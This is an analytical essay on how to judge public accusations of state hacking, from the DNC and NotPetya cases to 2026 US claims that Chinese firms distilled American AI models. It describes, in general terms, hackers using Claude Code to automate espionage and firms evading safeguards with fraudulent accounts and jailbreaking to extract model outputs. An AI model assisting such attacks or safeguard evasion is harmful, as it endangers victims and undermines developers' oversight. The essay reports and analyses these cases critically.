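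None of this much weakens the case that the GRU hacked the DNC. Ratcliffe's reviewers worked for a president who had long attacked the assessment, yet they focused their criticism on its judgment about what Putin wanted. The 2018 indictment doesn't mention Putin or depend on the disputed clause.

The popular charge that Russia hacked the Democrats to help Trump combines two claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 95 percent sure the GRU did it and 70 percent sure, if it did, that Putin wanted Trump to win. Their confidence in the combined charge should be 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67 percent. If the 2025 criticisms lower the second figure to 40 percent, the combined figure falls to 38 percent, but they should still be 95 percent sure about the GRU. A government that puts both claims in one sentence encourages people who doubt the claim about Putin's motive to reject the better-supported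 claim about the GRU too.

### Forged evidence

Another argument is aimed at the usual remedy, which is to ask for evidence.

1. Anyone can copy or alter digital evidence.
2. A government might forge it, or might itself believe someone else's forgery.
3. Outsiders often can't tell.

Published evidence therefore shouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already trust the government.

Forgeries have fooled governments. In 2002 American intelligence received documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, obtained copies in February 2003 and told the Security Council within weeks that they were fake. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office years before. Analysts exposed the false header in the Olympic Destroyer malware in a similar way.

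In both cases the forgery failed because outsiders could compare it with facts that the forger didn't control. That is a reason to publish more evidence, preferably of several kinds. The third premise is too strong as a general rule, but it holds for some of the evidence in the DNC case.

A dishonest official could have made up the indictment's list of searches on the Moscow server in 2018 by copying phrases from Guccifer 2.0's post, and readers have only the prosecutors' word that the list is real. The bitcoin evidence is much harder to invent. The indictment quotes a February 2016 request for exactly 0.026043 bitcoin, and anyone can look for that payment in the currency's public ledger, which nobody could have quietly changed two years later. But the ledger doesn't show who owned the wallets, so the link to the GRU also depends on records that the prosecutors hold.

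An official who invented the searches would also have needed many colleagues to stay silent, and would have risked exposure if any of the twelve officers came to trial. That makes forgery unlikely, but the argument depends on how American institutions work, and a reader in Moscow or Beijing may not find it convincing.

### Convenient timing

Governments often time their accusations to suit themselves. Critics argue that the political motives behind an accusation's timing may also shape its content, so people should discount accusations made at convenient times. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* agrees that behaviour in public attribution "can be strategic and even deceitful". In December 2016 a critic quoted by Fortune (2016) thought the case against Russia looked increasingly like "a domestic political operation run by the White House".

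The dates don't fit very well with the theory that the accusation was politically motivated. Politics seems mainly to have delayed it. DNC executives asked the government to blame Russia publicly in mid-June 2016, before WikiLeaks had released anything. An early accusation might have helped Clinton, whom Obama supported, but the administration waited until October and didn't impose sanctions until after she had lost. Banks thinks it probably feared escalation, wanted Russian cooperation over Syria and expected Clinton to win anyway. It would also have been reluctant to appear to be punishing Russia for her benefit.

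A government's motive for making an accusation is little help in judging whether the accusation is true, since a government would also be glad to publish a true one at a useful moment. Timing matters more if there is reason to think the government would have made the same accusation without evidence.

Political deadlines can also make the analysis worse. The White House wanted the intelligence assessment finished before Trump took office, but the CIA's reviewers saw no operational need for the hurry. They thought it had left analysts little time to consider other explanations. The time analysts had is a better basis for objecting to an attribution's timing than the question of who benefited.

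### Charges nobody can refute

The accused state almost always denies everything. The argument from denials goes like this:

1. Guilty and innocent governments both deny accusations, so a denial is no help in telling them apart.
2. An innocent government can't prove that it didn't do something, especially if it hasn't seen the evidence.
3. Nobody should believe a charge that the accused could not refute even if it were false.

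The first premise is nearly right. If every accused government issues a denial, a denial is evidence of neither innocence nor guilt. Whether the second premise holds depends on the accusation. Russia could only deny the October 2016 statement, but the 2018 indictment, like the later one over NotPetya, gave names and other details that Russia could have tried to disprove.

Some denials can be tested too. In June 2016 a journalist from the technology site Motherboard interviewed Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be Romanian, and asked him questions in Romanian. Romanian speakers found mistakes in his short replies, and he became evasive when the journalist pressed him. This made his claim much less credible, though it didn't show that he was Russian.

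This argument therefore succeeds against bare accusations, including most of those over NotPetya, and fails against detailed ones.

### Selective silence

The last argument concerns the accusations that governments don't make. Eichensehr notes that a state can have extensive evidence of who attacked it and still say nothing in public. If governments usually keep quiet about their own operations and their allies', the public record will greatly overrepresent their rivals' operations, and anyone who relies on it will suspect the wrong states too readily.

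There is good evidence that governments stay silent about some state cyber operations. No government formally blamed Britain for the intrusion at Belgacom. Journalists reported in detail that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet, but Western governments did not accuse either country. Governments can also stay silent about rivals. Banks writes that Obama received regular briefings before 2016 about Russian intrusions into government computers but did not name Russia publicly, partly because he needed its help over Syria.

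Selective accusation doesn't make any particular charge false, but it does undermine claims about which countries hack most when those claims rest only on a count of official accusations. It can also mislead investigators. If they take their starting probabilities from the public record, they will begin each case too suspicious of the countries usually accused, and weak clues may then be enough to meet the threshold for an accusation.

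### China's accusations against the United States

A fair standard of evidence should give the same result when the accuser and the accused change places, and China's accusations make this easy to test.

In May 2023 the United States and its closest allies blamed state-sponsored Chinese hackers for a campaign that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 they added that the hackers had got into American communications, energy, transport and water systems to prepare for sabotage in a crisis, and had been inside some networks for at least five years. Their advisories described the hackers' methods at length but gave outsiders very little they could use to test the link to the Chinese state. The hackers mostly used tools already on the victims' computers and hid behind hijacked routers, so there was little distinctive malware to publish.

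China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied with three reports in 2024. In the first, it argued that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal ransomware group, because some of Volt Typhoon's internet addresses also appeared in a security firm's research on such a group. It accused American agencies of inventing the link to China to get more money from Congress. In the third, it cited leaked American documents, including some about Marble, a CIA tool that disguises the origin of malware and can handle text in Chinese and Russian. It also claimed the support of more than fifty foreign experts but did not name them.

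Criminals and spies can use the same addresses, as the GRIZZLY STEPPE list showed, so the overlap is weak evidence. The story about Congress is another argument from timing. The Marble documents show that the CIA could disguise its code, but not that it did so here. The Chinese theories also conflict with each other, since a real criminal gang would not be an American invention. Still, China was right that the allies had not published proof of a state role. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. That account came from Americans, who were interpreting ambiguous remarks.

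China made several accusations of its own in 2025. In April, police in Harbin said they were seeking three people, whom they described as NSA employees, over attacks on the Asian Winter Games held there in February. They also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. The virus centre had counted about 270,000 attacks on the Games' systems from abroad, about 63 percent of them from American addresses. Such a count may include a lot of routine scanning, and American addresses don't identify the attackers. The police published nothing that would let outsiders connect the three people to the attacks.

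In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. It said that the NSA had spied on staff from March 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand of phone, then used stolen passwords and 42 hacking tools against the centre's network. An accompanying technical report described three kinds of tool and compared one with DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit. This resembles the FBI's first ground for blaming North Korea for the Sony hack, but it may be weaker, because a group called the Shadow Brokers put DanderSpritz on the internet in 2017 and anyone could have studied it since.

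In November China's virus centre suggested that American state hackers had stolen about 127,000 bitcoin from a mining business in 2020. American prosecutors had just announced that the government held roughly that amount and wanted to keep it as the proceeds of fraud, but the United States had not explained how it got the coins. Its possession of them makes the Chinese theory worth considering, though the government could also have seized the coins from whoever took them.

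| Accusation | Published evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| US and allies, Volt Typhoon, 2023–24 | Detailed methods, few distinctive files | The link to the Chinese state |
| China, reply on Volt Typhoon, 2024 | Shared addresses, leaked American documents | Any link between those documents and this campaign |
| China, Winter Games, April 2025 | Attack counts and three names | Any link between the names and the attacks |
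| China, time centre, October 2025 | Dates, methods, a comparison with an NSA toolkit | Proof that the NSA was the one using the tools |

China has sometimes published better evidence than this. In 2022 it accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. It reported that the intruders worked American office hours, took American holidays off and used tools that matched leaked NSA ones. In 2014, American prosecutors had relied on similar evidence about Shanghai office hours. Someone who found that evidence persuasive against China can't dismiss similar evidence against the United States just because a different country is accused.

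Anyone who believes a competent intelligence agency whenever it is confident would have to accept China's accusation over the time centre along with the American accusations. If they instead ask for evidence that outsiders can check, China's accusations over the Winter Games and the time centre fall short, and so do the Western statements on NotPetya and the FBI's statement on Sony. The 2018 indictment does better than any of these, although its link to the GRU still depends partly on unpublished records.

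Accusations from Washington or London arguably deserve more trust than those from Beijing, because open criticism should make false accusations rarer and shorter-lived. American security firms publicly contradicted the FBI over the Sony hack, and American journalists criticized the GRIZZLY STEPPE report in detail within days, whereas a Chinese firm would take a serious risk by contradicting the Ministry of State Security. An American accusation may therefore warrant a higher likelihood ratio, but how much higher should depend on each government's record, which for the United States and Britain includes mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons.

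An accusation can also be probable without being proved. China's charge against the NSA may well be true, since spying on foreign networks is the agency's job and a centre that keeps time for China's communications and power systems is an obvious target. But outsiders who believe it are relying mostly on what they already knew about the NSA, much as people who believed the FBI in December 2014 were relying on what they knew about North Korea.

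### What changes people's minds

Only a few experiments have tested how the public judges these accusations, and the three best suited to the question all studied Americans.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) presented 2,025 people with hypothetical cyberattacks that varied in several ways, including how certain the authorities were about the culprit. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. The researchers put the threshold for public support at about 60 percent certainty, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), but the threshold depended on who the suspect was. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

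A threshold of 60 percent is only slightly stricter than a balance of probabilities, and far below what the agencies mean by high confidence. It applies to supporting economic, diplomatic or military action, so people may believe an accusation on weaker evidence. Public opinion also depends on which country is accused, which makes it a poor safeguard against the errors that selective silence encourages. A government is least likely to be questioned at home when it accuses a country its voters already dislike.

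Who supports an accusation matters too. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found that Americans' support for using force after a cyberattack consistently increased when both political parties agreed on who was responsible. Leal and Musgrave ran two experiments for *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* on endorsements by politicians, intelligence agencies and independent groups. They found that Americans were polarised, particularly over the threat from Russia, as one would expect after the argument about interference in the 2016 election.

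These experiments varied the accuser's certainty, the suspect and the endorsers. They did not compare an accusation alone with one backed by logs, malware samples or a bitcoin trail, so they can't show how much publishing such evidence would change belief. They are even less informative about foreign governments, whose officials have their own analysts and may give a technical appendix more weight than American voters do.

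## Who else can check an accusation

Few people can judge a technical appendix, so most depend on someone else to check a government's accusation. A checker is independent if it has evidence the government didn't supply, reaches its conclusion by a different method, and has nothing to gain from the answer. Hardly any meet all three conditions.

CrowdStrike's finding about who stole clearance records from the US Office of Personnel Management fell short on evidence. In July 2015 the firm said it could "confirm" that the hackers were affiliated with the Chinese government, which American officials had not formally alleged. But Eichensehr records that CrowdStrike based its finding on its own analysis and on indicators it had received from the US government.

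Different investigators may also use the same method. At a 2020 workshop run by the Internet Governance Project, the analyst Timo Steffens explained that investigators had taken a shortcut in attributing WannaCry and NotPetya. They matched the malware to hacking groups that others had already linked to North Korea and Russia, and did not look for new evidence of the link to a country. If an earlier link was wrong, ten firms working separately could all repeat the mistake. The workshop's remedy was for analysts to write down their assumptions, for example that espionage is always state-sponsored, or that hackers live in the country they work for.

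A checker's interests affect how much its agreement should raise a reader's confidence in an accusation. In an invented example, a reader thinks an accusation is 70 percent likely to be true. A neutral laboratory and a contractor that wants the accuser's business would each confirm 90 percent of true accusations, but the laboratory would confirm only 10 percent of false ones, while the contractor would confirm 60 percent.

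| Checker | Reader's estimate if it confirms | Reader's estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral laboratory | 95% | 21% |
| Contractor | 78% | 37% |

The contractor's support for the accusation hardly matters, but its refusal is still quite informative. A biased checker is most useful when its conclusion hurts its own interests, as when a Russian firm blames Russia.

### Security firms

Security firms often have evidence that governments lack. Their software runs on customers' computers in many countries, and victims hire them to investigate, sometimes before telling the police. They can also make accusations much sooner than governments. Mandiant publicly accused Chinese military hackers more than a year before American prosecutors charged any of them.

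Private investigators also accuse states that Western governments leave alone, which partly makes up for those governments' selectivity. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, blamed the United Arab Emirates for trying to hack a human rights activist's phone. It also investigated spyware sent to Mexican journalists and lawyers, and found circumstantial evidence against the Mexican government but nothing conclusive against any particular agency.

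Naming a foreign intelligence service is good publicity, so firms have a reason to do it quickly. But they may also have reasons to keep quiet. Microsoft conceded in 2016 that an attacking state may be a customer, and that accusing it could seriously damage a company's business. Kaspersky, which is Russian, has described the work of an "Equation Group" that most experts take to be the NSA, without ever naming the United States. Firms can also face retaliation. After Mandiant published its report on the Chinese military, hackers emailed people infected copies of it.

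A security firm usually needs access from the victim to investigate an intrusion properly, and the victim may restrict what the firm publishes. The victim may also prefer to hear that the intruder was a foreign spy agency rather than a teenager, because that makes it look less careless. Firms that the victim hasn't hired must rely on what others release. When CrowdStrike's rivals confirmed its attribution of the hack of the Democratic National Committee, they could check which group had used the malware by comparing it with their own records of earlier attacks, but they had to trust others that the malware came from the committee's network.

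### AI developers

If hackers use a commercial AI model, its developer may have a record of everything they asked it to do. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used such records in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The tool automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

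Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. The company also didn't explain how it had connected the hackers to the Chinese state. It knew better than anyone what the hackers had typed, but their requests don't show who employed them.

The missing indicators matter less for defence than the critics suggested, because the hackers mostly used widely available tools whose files would not have identified anyone. But the critics seem right to fault the attribution for leaving indicators out. Other firms could have compared internet addresses, working hours or details of how the hackers had opened their accounts with their own records.

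Anthropic also had interests at stake. The announcement advertised the power of its model and the quality of its monitoring, and the company had lobbied for tighter limits on chip exports to China. On the other hand, it had to admit that hackers had got its product to attack people. Its accusation may well be correct, but outsiders were no better able to check the link to Beijing than they are to check most governments' accusations.

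Anthropic gave more detail about another operation in September 2026. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes Anthropic's account of a hacker called "JackPoterz", whose campaign hit more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic described the hacker's tools, including two families of Windows malware and a system for imitating government login pages. It also matched the hacker's behaviour to that of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, the SVR-linked group behind SolarWinds.

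This is better practice, because other firms have followed Midnight Blizzard for years and can check the comparison. The claim was also more cautious, since Anthropic described the activity as aligned with Russian espionage. But the comparison is another of Steffens's shortcuts, and it depends on earlier investigators having been right about who runs Midnight Blizzard.

The September report also casts doubt on a method many checkers have long shared, which is to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state. Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One of its examples was a Chinese-speaking operation, partly the work of undergraduates, that used Claude to find more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in a month. If a government and several security firms all infer a state's involvement from an attack's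 difficulty, they may now all be wrong for the same reason.

### Courts

A contested trial would test the evidence more severely than any rival firm could. Defence lawyers could cross-examine the investigators, hire an expert to inspect the original logs, and demand any evidence that pointed to someone else. In the case against Park Jin Hyok, they would surely ask which of the people sharing the email accounts had sent the messages to Sony.

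However, a trial might not test the evidence that convinced the government. American judges can let prosecutors replace a secret document with an unclassified summary. If the summary would leave the defendant unable to answer the charge, prosecutors may have to choose between revealing the secret and dropping the charge. They therefore have good reason to build their cases from email records and search warrants, even if an intercepted call persuaded the intelligence agencies.

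Accused officers almost never appear in court because their governments won't extradite them, and American federal courts can't begin a criminal trial without the defendant.

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, is a rare exception. Belgian police arrested him in 2018 after he travelled to Belgium to meet an American company's engineer, and he was extradited to Ohio. In 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage. For this crime, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, so the jury had to consider the connection to China, which it wouldn't in an ordinary hacking case. But a thief can know that a government will benefit without acting on its orders. Xu's case was also mainly about recruiting insiders, so the evidence was unlike the malware and server logs in most cyber attributions.

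Some countries try people in their absence. A Dutch court tried four men over the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. Only one sent lawyers to contest the evidence, and he was the only one acquitted, in November 2022. The judges might have acquitted him even without a defence, but the case is a reason to be careful about treating an unanswered indictment as proof.

The International Court of Justice could examine the case against a state, but only if both the accuser and the accused have accepted its jurisdiction. A government that denies hacking has little reason to accept it.

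### Proposals for an international body

Neither firms nor courts can fully check accusations, so several groups have proposed an international organisation to investigate major cyber operations. Microsoft suggested one in 2016, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A year later, researchers at the think tank RAND, whose work Microsoft had funded, proposed a "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium" with no government members. Academics have preferred a looser network. *Scholars lead push on developing independent, transnational centers to 'vet' cyber-attack attributions* (Baksh, 2019) described their plan as a kind of peer review.

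| | Microsoft | RAND | Academic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations | Researchers and organisations from several countries |
| Role of states | Members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | No membership, though they could volunteer evidence | Independent of states |
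| Handling of evidence | Governments and companies submit evidence for peer review | The victim opens its network, and members analyse the data separately before conferring | Analysts state their assumptions and repeat each other's studies |
| Publication | In some cases, under agreed criteria | In every case, with a confidence level and any dissent | Still under discussion in 2020 |

RAND's procedure is the best designed for independence. Members would form their own views before hearing their colleagues', and anyone with an interest in the case could respond to the findings before publication. The consortium would choose its cases from those that victims brought to it, and it would not recommend punishments. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, another think tank, had proposed a much more powerful body, a council of states that could hear the accused government's defence and award damages.

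Microsoft wanted governments to take part in its proposed body partly so that they would accept the results. But it also wanted members from all five states with permanent seats on the Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, which are among the states most often suspected of hacking. It praised the International Atomic Energy Agency's habit of deciding by consensus. If the new body needed everyone's agreement, any of those states could block a finding against itself.

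RAND excluded states from the consortium because they would try to shape its findings and steer it away from their own operations. States also often refuse to publish their evidence. But companies have interests too. RAND considered asking technology and telecoms companies for money, and such companies may have made the product that the hackers broke into. It also listed Huawei, Kaspersky and CrowdStrike as possible members. Including companies from different countries would make it harder for one country to control the consortium, but they might often disagree along national lines.

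A consortium without governments would also lack their intelligence. RAND accepted that some attributions would be impossible without it, and proposed that the consortium say so in those cases. A private consortium could often identify the hacking group but have to stop short of naming a state, as the firms behind Operation Blockbuster did in the Sony case.

Eichensehr thinks a new body would be useful, but that it should add to the governments, firms and researchers already making attributions, not replace them. If everyone relied on one organisation, its mistakes or loss of reputation would discredit every attribution it made. It would also be slow, because it would have to wait for its most hesitant members, and it would have the resources for only a few investigations. With many attributors, a Chinese company could help investigate Russia without joining an investigation of China. She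 adds that a central body would matter less if accusers published enough evidence for others to check their claims.

She also expects different attributors to convince different audiences. A foreign ministry might trust an ally's intelligence service, while a programmer might trust a firm that published its data. This is an advantage, but it also lets people choose whichever attributor agrees with them. When Norse blamed former Sony employees, anyone who distrusted the FBI had an expert to quote. Having many attributors helps only if people can compare their evidence, so her argument for having several depends heavily on her argument for disclosure.

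Weapons inspectors offer an encouraging precedent. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) describes how Britain turned to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not decide who had used it. This still made Britain's accusation against Russia more credible. Later that year, member states gave the organisation power to help identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks.

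A cyber body could start the same way, by confirming what the malware did and which group had used it before. But the chemical inspectors had a treaty that banned the weapons outright, and no such treaty exists for hacking. Many of the governments whose support a cyber body would need also spy through computer networks.

None of the proposals has produced a body with any authority, probably mainly because states with strong cyber capabilities have little interest in one. Shany and Schmitt inferred this lack of interest from workshops they held with officials and experts. Those states believe they can already identify and punish attackers with their allies' help. Weaker states were more interested, but they have less money and intelligence to contribute. Efrony, in *An International Attribution Mechanism*, adds that silence and ambiguity help states that hack preserve their freedom to operate.

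The CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation launched in 2019, came closest to putting these ideas into practice. It set out to help civilian victims and investigate sophisticated attacks, but said from the start that it did not plan to attribute them to any state or group.

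## The 2026 accusations that Chinese firms copied American models

With no international body to examine the evidence, outsiders had to judge the American accusations of 2026 from whatever companies and officials chose to publish. The accusations concerned distillation, in which a firm trains its own model on another model's answers. Someone who says that a Chinese firm "distilled" an American model may be making up to three claims:

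1. Querying: the firm put a very large number of questions to the American model, usually through accounts that broke the developer's rules.
2. Training: the firm trained its own product on the answers.
3. Ability: those answers explain why the product is so good.

A firm might query a rival's model only to compare it with its own, so querying does not prove training. It might also train on the answers and gain little from them. Evidence of querying is the easiest to find, because American developers have records of who asked their models what. Evidence of training is harder to find, because the training happens on the accused firm's computers. Measuring how much the answers helped is harder still, because it would require comparing the product with a version trained without them.

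### The companies' disclosures

On 12 February OpenAI released a memo to a House of Representatives committee alleging that the Chinese company DeepSeek had stolen OpenAI's intellectual property to build its own models, according to the think tank FDD's brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

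Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek.

Anthropic had "high confidence" in each attribution. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check the matches.

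They also can't check how Anthropic divided the traffic. The firms bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A mistake in separating the requests could greatly change the count for one firm without making the whole accusation false.

The evidence about training was best for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was developing. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A rival might do that to evaluate the model, but an evaluation would hardly require millions of exchanges.

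Anthropic also said that the Chinese firms' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It gave no measurements to support this claim about their ability. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it argued in the same post that distillation strengthened the case for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three firms had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

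### The April memorandum

In April the State Department told its diplomats to draw attention to copying by Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to a cable seen by Reuters (*China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026).

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running distillation campaigns. He named no firm. Asia Times quotes him as saying that the entities used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (wording requests so that a model breaks its rules).

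The memorandum's figure for the number of accounts is close to Anthropic's. If Kratsios took the figure from the companies, the memorandum gave their accusation the government's backing but added little evidence, much as New Zealand did when it supported its allies' attribution of NotPetya.

In the memorandum, the government promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable, according to The Next Web. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Officials could accuse "foreign entities" based on a general pattern, but they would need evidence about a specific company to put it on that list.

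### Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that the company claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced widely available model. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Fable 5 in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights.

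Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's report *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. This accusation was much more specific than the one in April and easier to dispute.

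Moonshot denied the accusation. Critics, including the AI researchers Braden Hancock and Nathan Lambert, objected that Kratsios had published no evidence and that only about two weeks had passed between Fable's return to public use on 1 July and K3's release. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported similar complaints about the evidence and noted that some researchers credited K3's own technical innovations.

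The complaint about evidence was fair. Kratsios's post gave outsiders nothing to examine, so they could reasonably have treated it like any other unsupported accusation from a government with an interest in the outcome.

The timing is a good objection to the ability claim but a weak one to the other two. Fable first appeared in June, so Moonshot may have had access to it for up to about six weeks. Even in two weeks, a firm could collect a million answers by sending about 50 requests a minute, or one every ten minutes from each of 500 accounts.

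Moonshot could not have built K3 from nothing in that time. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, which usually takes months, and then tune it on much smaller sets of examples. A company with a large cluster of chips could tune a model on a million answers within days. Moonshot could therefore have had K3 nearly finished in June and used Fable's answers to improve it. If so, Kratsios was right that Moonshot used Fable, and the critics were right that most of the work had come earlier.

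Lambert also argued, in *The Distillation Panic* in May, that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training method with the abuse of accounts and safeguards, according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026). All large developers distil models, including their own. The wrongdoing Anthropic described was mostly in how the firms got access, for instance through false accounts.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed to watermarks, which are patterns that a developer can hide in its model's answers. If a later model reproduced such a pattern, that could be good evidence that it was trained on those answers. To check this, outsiders would need to know the pattern and how often it appeared in models that had never learned from Fable. Without those details, Bessent's claim was another assertion they had to take on trust.

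### What the September advisory added

On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published joint advisory AA26-251A, on the copying of American models by Chinese firms. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

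The agencies said the firms sent requests to American developers directly, through cloud companies, and through services that offer many models and automatically hide details about the user. The firms also used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a provider blocked one route, the firms' systems automatically switched to another. CyberInsider adds that the firms ran quality checks to detect whether a provider had started giving them worse answers on purpose.

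This partly answered the complaint that the government had shown nothing. The agencies listed the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had allegedly copied and the skills the firms were after, but did not explain in those passages how they knew. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, wrote that the advisory provided no evidence at all. It would be fairer to call it a detailed set of allegations, which critics can at least try to disprove.

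Some details are wrong or confusing. The agencies said DeepSeek did the copying for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after the original R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions and given the wrong dates.

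Moonshot's list has 18 entries, two of which, "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", are names for the same Google model. Another entry is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot needed no fraudulent account to learn from it. These errors suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, as with the addresses in GRIZZLY STEPPE, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

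It is also unclear how much of the advisory is independent of the companies. The agencies repeated Anthropic's February account of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. They also cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Other claims seem harder for one developer to establish alone, such as the claim that a Chinese firm has a central system for spreading requests among several American developers. A developer sees only the requests that reach its own models, so investigators would need either pooled records or a source with knowledge of the firm. The government may have had such a source, but readers can't tell.

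The table sets out what each accuser offered on Moonshot.

| Claim | Anthropic, February | Kratsios, July | The agencies, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | 3.4 million exchanges, and metadata matching senior staff | An assertion about Fable | A list of models, and routes used by the Chinese firms |
| Training | An inference from the kind of questions | An assertion that Fable's answers went into K3 | The same assertion, and another about GPT-4o and the earlier Kimi K2 |
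| Ability | A general statement about Chinese firms' progress | No estimate of how much Fable helped | An inference from the campaigns' scale and sophistication |

Anthropic published its February post before Fable existed, so the post's figures support the claim that Moonshot habitually queried Claude, but not that it queried Fable. That habit makes Kratsios's accusation more plausible, but the public still has only the government's word about Fable itself. In their passage on Moonshot, the agencies wrote that it had extracted "significant" Fable data but did not say when, which leaves the objection about timing unanswered. They dated Moonshot's wider campaign to mid-2025 or earlier. If that is right, K3 could have benefited from a year of copying from older models, whatever happened in July.

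### How much the answers explain

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is stronger evidence of how much the firms wanted the answers than of how much they gained from them. Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the trillions used in the first stage of training a large model, though a small set of excellent examples can make a big difference at the tuning stage.

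Moonshot's technical report offers a partial alternative explanation. According to Latent Space, it describes changes to the model's architecture and a final stage in which Moonshot trained several specialist models and combined their skills by distillation. The teachers in that stage were Moonshot's own models, but those models could themselves have learned from Claude. The report therefore does not settle the dispute, though it would be a mistake to treat all of K3's engineering as a cover story.

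K3's test results also don't settle whether it was copied from American models. K3 beat Fable 5 at front-end coding, which it could not have done by imitating Fable alone, but its training might have combined Fable's answers with lessons from other models and its own practice. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers found K3's hacking skills significantly below those of other frontier models. That result is also compatible with copying, because developers often train their models to refuse requests for help with hacking, so a firm that copied their answers would collect few good examples.

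Bessent made the strongest version of the ability claim on the day of the advisory, telling an audience in Dallas that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". Even if every allegation in the advisory is true, that conclusion does not follow, because a firm can start from a rival's answers and then improve on them. K3 was already ahead on at least one test.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

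The agencies wrote that the six firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The first joint American statement on SolarWinds also hedged with "likely". SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the copying, and presented the government's awareness only as an inference.

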